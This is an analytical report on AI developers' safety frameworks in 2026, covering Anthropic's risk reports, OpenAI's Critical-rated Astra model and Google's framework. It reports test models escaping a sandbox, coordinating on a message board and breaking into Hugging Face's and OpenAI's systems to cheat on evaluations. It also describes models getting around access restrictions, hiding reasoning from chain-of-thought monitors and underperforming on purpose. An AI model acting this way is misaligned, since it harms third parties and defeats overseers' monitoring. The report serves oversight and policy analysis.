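Anthropic has published two Risk Reports, in February and August 2026, just within the six-month limit. The August report is 186 pages long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that existing controls would probably catch most harmful behaviour. The same chapter covers weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

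In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A company that only wanted to reassure people could have left this out, but the gap also shows that a safeguard can fail for eleven months while the policy behind it stays in force.

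METR has reviewed parts of both reports, and its comments on the first were severe. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the conclusion was right. After the review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

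*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the reviewers' work for METR on the August report as relatively lightweight. They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That may be true, and publishing it could increase the risk the policy is meant to reduce. But because of the redactions, readers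 cannot check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement.

The reviews were still useful. Without METR, the public would have known that Anthropic put the acceleration below 2, but not that the private figures implied 1.97. But no rule guaranteed these reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of any Risk Report since April 2026, but it had not demanded one for the August report when thezvi wrote about that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

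### The Roadmap's goals

By 19 October 2026 Anthropic had closed five of the goals it had set in February.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided not to set a further goal |
| Start long-term security projects | 1 April | Recorded as complete on 2 April; follow-up work broadly finished by 30 September |
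| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its published principles | 1 October | Retired on 19 October, partly unfinished |
| Automated red-teaming that matches the bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |

This is a good record of meeting deadlines, though Anthropic chose the goals and graded the results itself. Some of the early goals were also easy, since they only required Anthropic to write a report or choose a project.

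The changes show more about how the Roadmap works under pressure. In May Anthropic postponed part of a security project from 15 May to 30 September. The project was to test how staff could work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. Anthropic wanted those staff to work on more immediate improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, which suggests that its priorities had changed. By October Anthropic had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan.

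The goal on Claude's principles is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to regularly check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with those principles. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed, so it stopped running them routinely. Anthropic based that change on evidence, but the checks may have been too weak to catch more. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date while it considered a replacement. Anthropic has promised to try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them, but it is the only judge of whether it did so here.

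### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to handle this stage safely.

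The decision is evidence against the prediction that a company without a binding promise will never hold back a product. It also gives competitors some of the credible signal that Williams and Freund feared would disappear with the old commitment. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause when it chooses, and a pause in general release does not by itself stop the company from training such models or using them internally. The AI research threshold is mainly about internal use, because a model can speed up Anthropic's research without being released to customers.

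## OpenAI's Astra: stronger safeguards after an incident and a crossed threshold

OpenAI slowed some of its work in the summer of 2026, months before Anthropic paused its releases. In July, OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Soon afterwards, tests of a different model, Astra, suggested that it might cross the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI tightened its controls, limited access to Astra's most dangerous abilities and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became so capable, but it took these steps before rewriting it.

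### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The Critical threshold for cyber depends on what a model can do with zero-days, which are flaws in software that its developers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. An exploit is a working method of attacking a system through a flaw, and a hardened system has extra protection against such attacks.

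| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| What OpenAI must do during development | Protect the model with strong security; add safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
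| What OpenAI must do before release | Add strong safeguards against misuse | Show that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

At the Critical level, OpenAI has to act even if it never plans to release the model. Even inside the company, a model that can break into hardened systems might attack OpenAI's infrastructure or get past the controls meant to contain it.

The halt is an if-then commitment, but in April 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what would end it. The framework gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none for the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

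The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

Management also appoints the advisory group for one-year terms and can decide without it. Unlike the rules for the EPA Administrator, the framework does not require management to explain publicly why it has departed from its advisers' advice. The framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, much as Anthropic's framework does.

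### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, while OpenAI was testing how good they were at cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) had reduced the models' safeguards because a model that refuses to attack looks less capable than it is. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them.

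Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The models looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws that let them reach the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this, and OpenAI locked it away after the incident.

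The models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its side and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

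OpenAI already had a technical control that might have helped. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works and look for signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring.

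People had also missed earlier warnings. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the internet in late May and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. In early July, OpenAI's security staff dealt with an outage the models had caused. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was, and the evaluations resumed.

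According to OpenAI's timeline, the first unintended internet access occurred on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led to a full investigation. Some staff had already noticed the problem, so better detection alone would not have removed the delay. They needed a rule on whom to tell and who could stop the run. OpenAI says it is now clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can approve a restart.

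OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organisation, to analyse the models' behaviour. They published 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excludes the warnings in May and June, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on them.

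### From the warning to the release

Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI applied what it learned from the incident to Astra's development.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| After the incident | OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume |
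| 7 August | OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical | Monitored all of Astra's work as an agent; tightened isolation and protection of its weights; paused work that did not meet the new requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI explained the slowdown and promised to revise its framework | Required monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model |
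| 28 August | OpenAI restarted a large training run | Applied new safety and security requirements to the run |
| 1 September | OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | Planned to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first |
| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra | Monitored customers' tool-using work; applied stricter refusals to higher-risk accounts |

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it began adding safeguards without waiting for proof. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, which a White House official described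 as voluntary. OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios thought the Astra delay might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed one of its own models over cyber risks.

OpenAI did slow its training, but only in part. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results, for models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this pause to the Hugging Face incident. Afterwards, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and held back some larger runs for longer. These were for future versions of Astra, so the run that restarted on 28 August was not part of training the model released six days later.

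The monitoring starts with detectors that use little computing to check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors, so 100 chips running the models would need the equivalent of about 20 more for monitoring. That share may fall, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers.

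OpenAI also lost research time. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

### Controls changed before the written framework

OpenAI made these changes while its April 2025 framework was still in force. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and prepared to release it under the old framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but had not committed to doing so.

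Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule is debatable. The rule required it to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can argue that it complied in August, when it defined new requirements and stopped any work on Astra that did not meet them. The safeguards were running by the time it formally declared the model Critical. But OpenAI chose the requirements, tested Astra against them and decided that the model passed. It published a description of its safeguards, but not a general standard for Critical models that outsiders could apply to Astra or the next model.

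Unlike a company following an FDA change control plan, OpenAI had not set in advance the standard its safeguards had to meet. It was deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed while preparing one for release, which made it harder to tell whether the release date influenced the requirements. OpenAI wrote an internal report on the safeguards, which its Safety Advisory Group used for its recommendation. The public summary leaves out details that could help attackers.

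OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite by early December. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework, issued on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company complies with laws in California and the EU and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In late September, OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework's High level to classify two smaller models. In November, it added a lifecycle policy and embedded outside assessors. If the assessors can choose what to examine, they could avoid the main limitation of the METR and Redwood analysis, which was that OpenAI set its dates.

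Changing the controls first was sensible in an emergency. If OpenAI had waited for a new framework, Astra's training might have continued with weaker monitoring, or stopped for longer than necessary. But if a control isn't in a published document, a company can loosen it without anyone outside noticing. Because developers had published their commitments, Zhu could trace how they weakened them. If OpenAI reduced its monitoring of internal research next year, there might be no earlier text to check the change against.

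OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year. Like EPA's five-year reviews, this annual review does not require any changes.

### Evidence that Astra crossed the threshold

OpenAI gave Astra a widely used web browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the browser build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system and took control of it within 12 hours.

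Astra's score of 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then used a different one that it remembered. On a new set of more recent flaws, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. Since the Critical threshold requires success against hardened systems, OpenAI could have used this result to argue for a lower rating. Instead, it gave more weight to its own experts' tests and chose the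 rating with stricter requirements.

Later outside evidence supports that choice. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every completed run, both Astra and its successor took over the range, a simulated hardened company network for practising attacks, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

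The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so a real company might be harder to break into. The institute also ran the tests with safeguards off, so they measure the models' abilities, not how well OpenAI prevents customers from using those abilities.

### Tests of the safeguards against misuse

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many attacks succeeded. The 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

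The comparison is unfair to the older model, however, because OpenAI instructed the AI models that wrote the attacks to defeat earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally strong models each give in to 10 percent of attacks, independently of each other. If a test used only attacks that beat the first model, the first would refuse 0 percent of them and the second would refuse 90 percent. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, but it still favours Astra.

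The improvement is more credible because half the test prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, and because Astra also did better in conversations where the attacker could adjust its approach after each answer.

A refusal rate of 91.5 percent would still be too low if refusals were the only safeguard. If an attacker tried ten prompts, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

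1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59 percent

In reality the attempts would not be independent, and Astra also runs behind filters that this test left out. Four private red-teaming firms attacked the model with those filters on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which layer had blocked them. OpenAI's own automated attacks found new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them. As with Anthropic's filters, other testers may still succeed.

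OpenAI also uses trusted access, giving vetted users abilities that it withholds from the public. Security staff often need to build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, but a criminal could use the same exploit. Astra completed 2.4 percent of exploit-building tasks with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. With Daybreak Blue, it also completed 100 percent of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

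This makes vetting and account security part of the safeguard. Someone who steals a Daybreak Blue account gets much more help than a member of the public, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account protection. Even Daybreak Blue users could complete only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could wrongly slow or stop legitimate users' tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more of these disruptions at launch than it ultimately wants, and planned to reduce them later. Anthropic took the same approach with its biology filter for Claude Fable 5.

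### Tests of the model's own behaviour

The Hugging Face incident involved no malicious user, so OpenAI also needed to know whether Astra would break rules on its own. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the incident and planted extra targets in the surrounding systems. Attacking these targets could help a model cheat but was outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted substantial attacks on them in 55.4 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none.

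OpenAI designed this test after the incident, but says it did not train Astra on similar traps. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the result suggests that this training carried over to a new situation. However, the test covers only two planted targets in one unusual setting. In a different test, Astra tried to get around warnings or access restrictions during ordinary office work 19 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a test without failures does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

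In the broadest comparison, which used more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the flags came from a monitor that judged the models' written reasoning, and Astra is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. The test with planted targets avoids this problem because it counts attacks regardless of what the model wrote.

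OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11 percent of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming. This matters for any policy based on capability thresholds, because a model that hid its abilities could test below a threshold it had actually crossed.

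OpenAI found this mainly by instructing Astra to evade the monitor, and has not shown that the model does so in ordinary use. But in another experiment, simply telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning led it to reveal less. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack in that experiment.

The UK AI Security Institute tested related abilities for the system card. It found that Astra could control the content of its reasoning on 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. The institute concluded that these abilities could help the model evade monitoring, but it had limited time and did not test whether Astra could do so.

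OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use also has gaps. It does not cover every way of using Astra, and because it runs alongside the model, it may intervene only after a harmful action has happened.

### Criticism of the release and its speed

Two weeks after Astra's release, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, a competitor, criticised how quickly OpenAI had put it on the market. They described a worrying decline in the transparency of Astra's reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Shah and Dragan argued that competition can weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning transparent, and that regulation could help. But they think companies can keep building more capable models if they design them to be transparent.

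DeepMind competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in criticising Astra. But OpenAI's own tests support the facts behind the criticism, and OpenAI disclosed the decline on the day of release. It argued then that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that most evidence of evasion came from tests in which researchers asked the model for it. This is a reasonable case that Astra is safer than its predecessor today, but it does not address the concern about the trend, because each model that is harder to monitor leaves OpenAI with less evidence about the next.

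The release came 27 days after the warning, which shows that a developer can change its controls much faster than regulators usually change rules. But the work took longer than that, because OpenAI had started securing its research systems in July and built Astra's misuse safeguards on those it already had for GPT-5.6. A company starting from nothing might need much longer.

Outsiders cannot tell how long the safeguards delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date before the warning. The company may have given up a month of sales or a few days. It released Astra two days after the Critical finding, so the public had little time to examine the finding before customers had the model.

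Most importantly, the speed is little evidence of whether the safeguards are adequate. Astra has stronger protections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can do more damage if someone gets past them. With safeguards off, a typical attack by its successor on the UK institute's hardest network cost $168. A jailbreak, a stolen Daybreak Blue account or a stolen copy of the weights is therefore worth more to an attacker than it was a model generation earlier.

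## Company safety frameworks compared: scores, compliance and direction of change

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Anthropic scored highest, with only 34 percent, and OpenAI came second with 33 percent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports a median of 18 percent and a low of 8 percent, for the Canadian developer Cohere.

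At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve are those that had published one by December 2025. France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI were among the eight that had not.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from risk management in older industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scores 0 on a criterion it never mentions, 50 if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 if nobody could reasonably ask for more. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. One researcher scored governance and another everything else, and then two more checked all the results for consistency.

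The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally. Anthropic's total, for example, is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34 percent

| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

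The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. Companies could improve most in governance, where they can imitate the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators already have. Some of the methods needed to analyse risks may not exist yet.

The companies scored lowest in basic areas. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept, because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" that outsiders can't measure. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

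SaferAI chose a deliberately demanding standard and checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore does not mean that it is a third as safe as a nuclear operator, and a company could score well for setting a precise threshold that is far too high. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. It graded Anthropic on version 2.2 of its policy, before the company dropped its promise to hold back.

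### Written promises and actual conduct

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how far a document and a company's behaviour can diverge. It scored 75 percent for promising to publish its risk assessments, level with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft for the highest mark. Yet it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their test results.

The ranking also changes when graders look beyond the frameworks. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google 20. AI Lab Watch, which also counts work such as safety research and model cards, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5. A company whose models are not yet dangerous can make ambitious promises that require little of it for now. That may be one reason companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria.

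*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. It scored companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the US government in 2023. Scores ranged from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 60 percent. But many of the commitments were vague, the White House had created no way to monitor them, and much of what the companies did can't be determined from public information. A low score may mean that a company broke its commitments or only that it published little.

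Public information about Chinese companies has similar gaps. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek has no framework for SaferAI to grade. It has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not published the results.

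Governments could check companies' conduct directly, but few seem ready to. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness, using public information through August 2026. Most had done more to set up institutions than to evaluate models or verify compliance. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment does not rate companies, and it has the same limitation as SaferAI's, since a country can have a good plan on paper and never use it.

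### Google's earlier warning levels

Google came fifth in SaferAI's ranking and has since revised its framework. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts four editions in 23 months. The latest, version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026.

Google's main capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, are levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google already had slightly lower alert thresholds to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added tracked capability levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

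Google's framework has two tracked levels so far. A model reaches one if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a significant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It reaches the other if it can understand its situation and get around basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

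Google's response depends on which line a model crosses:

- At an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. This usually means adding safeguards, but if Google thinks the model is still far from the critical level, it can move the alert threshold instead.
- At a tracked level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and an internal body must find it acceptable before an outside release.
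- At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

A tracked level lets engineers start work on safeguards before the most dangerous ability arrives. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed something similar in July 2025. In their model framework, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a "yellow line" calls for more protection and oversight, and a "red line" can stop a model's development or release.

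*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, describes the new levels as a real improvement but vague. The two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain. Google also does not say which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level, or who at the company can block a release. If staff have to settle such questions after a worrying result, they could lose much of the time that the earlier warning was meant to give them.

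### Gemini 4 Argon and trusted access

Google began releasing its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that Google was still strengthening its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons development. The only outsiders with access were members of Fairwind, Google's trusted access programme for cyber defenders. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that developers, businesses and consumers were to get it later.

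Fairwind opened on 3 September with a smaller model and had signed up more than 650 organisations by the end of the month. Its members get Argon without the guardrails that normally limit help with cyberattacks.

Trusted access grants access based on who the user is, which helps when a request alone does not reveal its purpose. Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). If only security teams have access at first, they can fix such a flaw before attackers get a model that can find it.

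The method has its own weak points. Account theft, already a concern for OpenAI's Astra programme, becomes more likely as the number of members grows. Suppose each of 650 organisations independently has a 0.1 percent chance of losing control of an account in a given month. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.48, or 48 percent

Developers therefore still need to monitor trusted users and be able to cut them off quickly. A small clinic outside such a programme benefits only if someone else fixes the flaw and the clinic installs the update.

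Google's framework treats small, private releases more leniently than public ones. It lets Google skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to "a small number of trusted testers", if an internal body accepts the remaining risk. The framework sets no maximum size for such releases, so it is unclear whether a programme with 650 member organisations could qualify.

The rules for use inside Google are looser still. Thousands of employees were already using Argon by the day of its first release, and internal teams have the version without cyber guardrails. Google has to find the remaining misuse risk acceptable before an outside release, but not before internal use. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough against misuse by its own staff. It is stricter about loss of control, because once a model reaches the stealth level, high-risk internal uses need approval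 too. According to Riley, separate monitors watch Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it goes beyond what a user intended.

Google's reporting has improved since April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to governments. Google also would not say whether it had given that model to US or British government evaluators. In October 2026, it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long. The report covers outside tests in every area of misuse and examines whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests about weapons. It concludes that AI is automating parts of Google's AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole process.

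In doing this, Google went beyond its framework, which does not promise to publish test results. Its timing was less impressive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which set out Google's approach to the model's safety, appeared on 13 October, almost two weeks after the first outsiders got access. Dragan was one of the two Google DeepMind researchers who had criticised OpenAI in September for releasing Astra so quickly.

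### Which revisions strengthened the rules

SaferAI compared old and new versions of the Google and xAI frameworks and noted one thing OpenAI had dropped. The table combines those findings with Google's April 2026 changes.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Left out an earlier plan for a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk | Weakened |
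| August 2025 | xAI | Replaced outside red-teaming of its safeguards with an option to show outsiders unredacted documents | Weakened |
| August 2025 | xAI | Changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "may notify" | Weakened |
| September 2025 | Google | Removed a figure, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from its AI research threshold | Weakened |
| September 2025 | Google | Replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function" | Weakened |
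| September 2025 | Google | Allowed itself to take rivals' models into account when judging risk | Weakened |
| April 2026 | Google | Added the two tracked levels | Strengthened |
| April 2026 | Google | Recommended stronger protection of model weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals | Strengthened |
| April 2026 | Google | Added a glossary and a short description of its internal governance | Restated |

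Counting the rows would be misleading because SaferAI was listing changes that had lowered a company's score, and the xAI text from February 2025 was only a draft. Comparing Google's latest version with the previous one is more informative. The latest version strengthens the framework in new places but mostly does not reverse the changes that weakened the previous one. It still gives no figure for the AI research threshold and still does not name the councils.

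Google's change log lists the additions in version 3.1 but gives only a date for version 3.0, so it does not show the weakenings that SaferAI found in that version. Anthropic explained its own version 3.0 at length, but Zhu found gaps in the explanation. Anthropic announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention that one of them was a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

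### Clauses about rivals

Several companies allow themselves to do less if a competitor does less, though the conditions differ. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the strictest. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

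When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is low enough to release a model, it may consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected. It may also accept weaker security for its model weights than it recommends, if that security at least matches what others apply to similar models. Google does not have to announce that it has done either. Rivals' security measures are largely secret, so outsiders would struggle to check whether Google's security matches theirs, and Google might too.

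Under Meta's framework, a model crosses the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two companies develop the same dangerous ability, the second could therefore argue that its model never crossed the threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites researchers who fear that such clauses could lower standards across the industry. When one company lowers its safeguards, it also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves. If ten releases in a row each increased the existing risk by 5 percent, every company could call its own contribution small, but the total risk would rise by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

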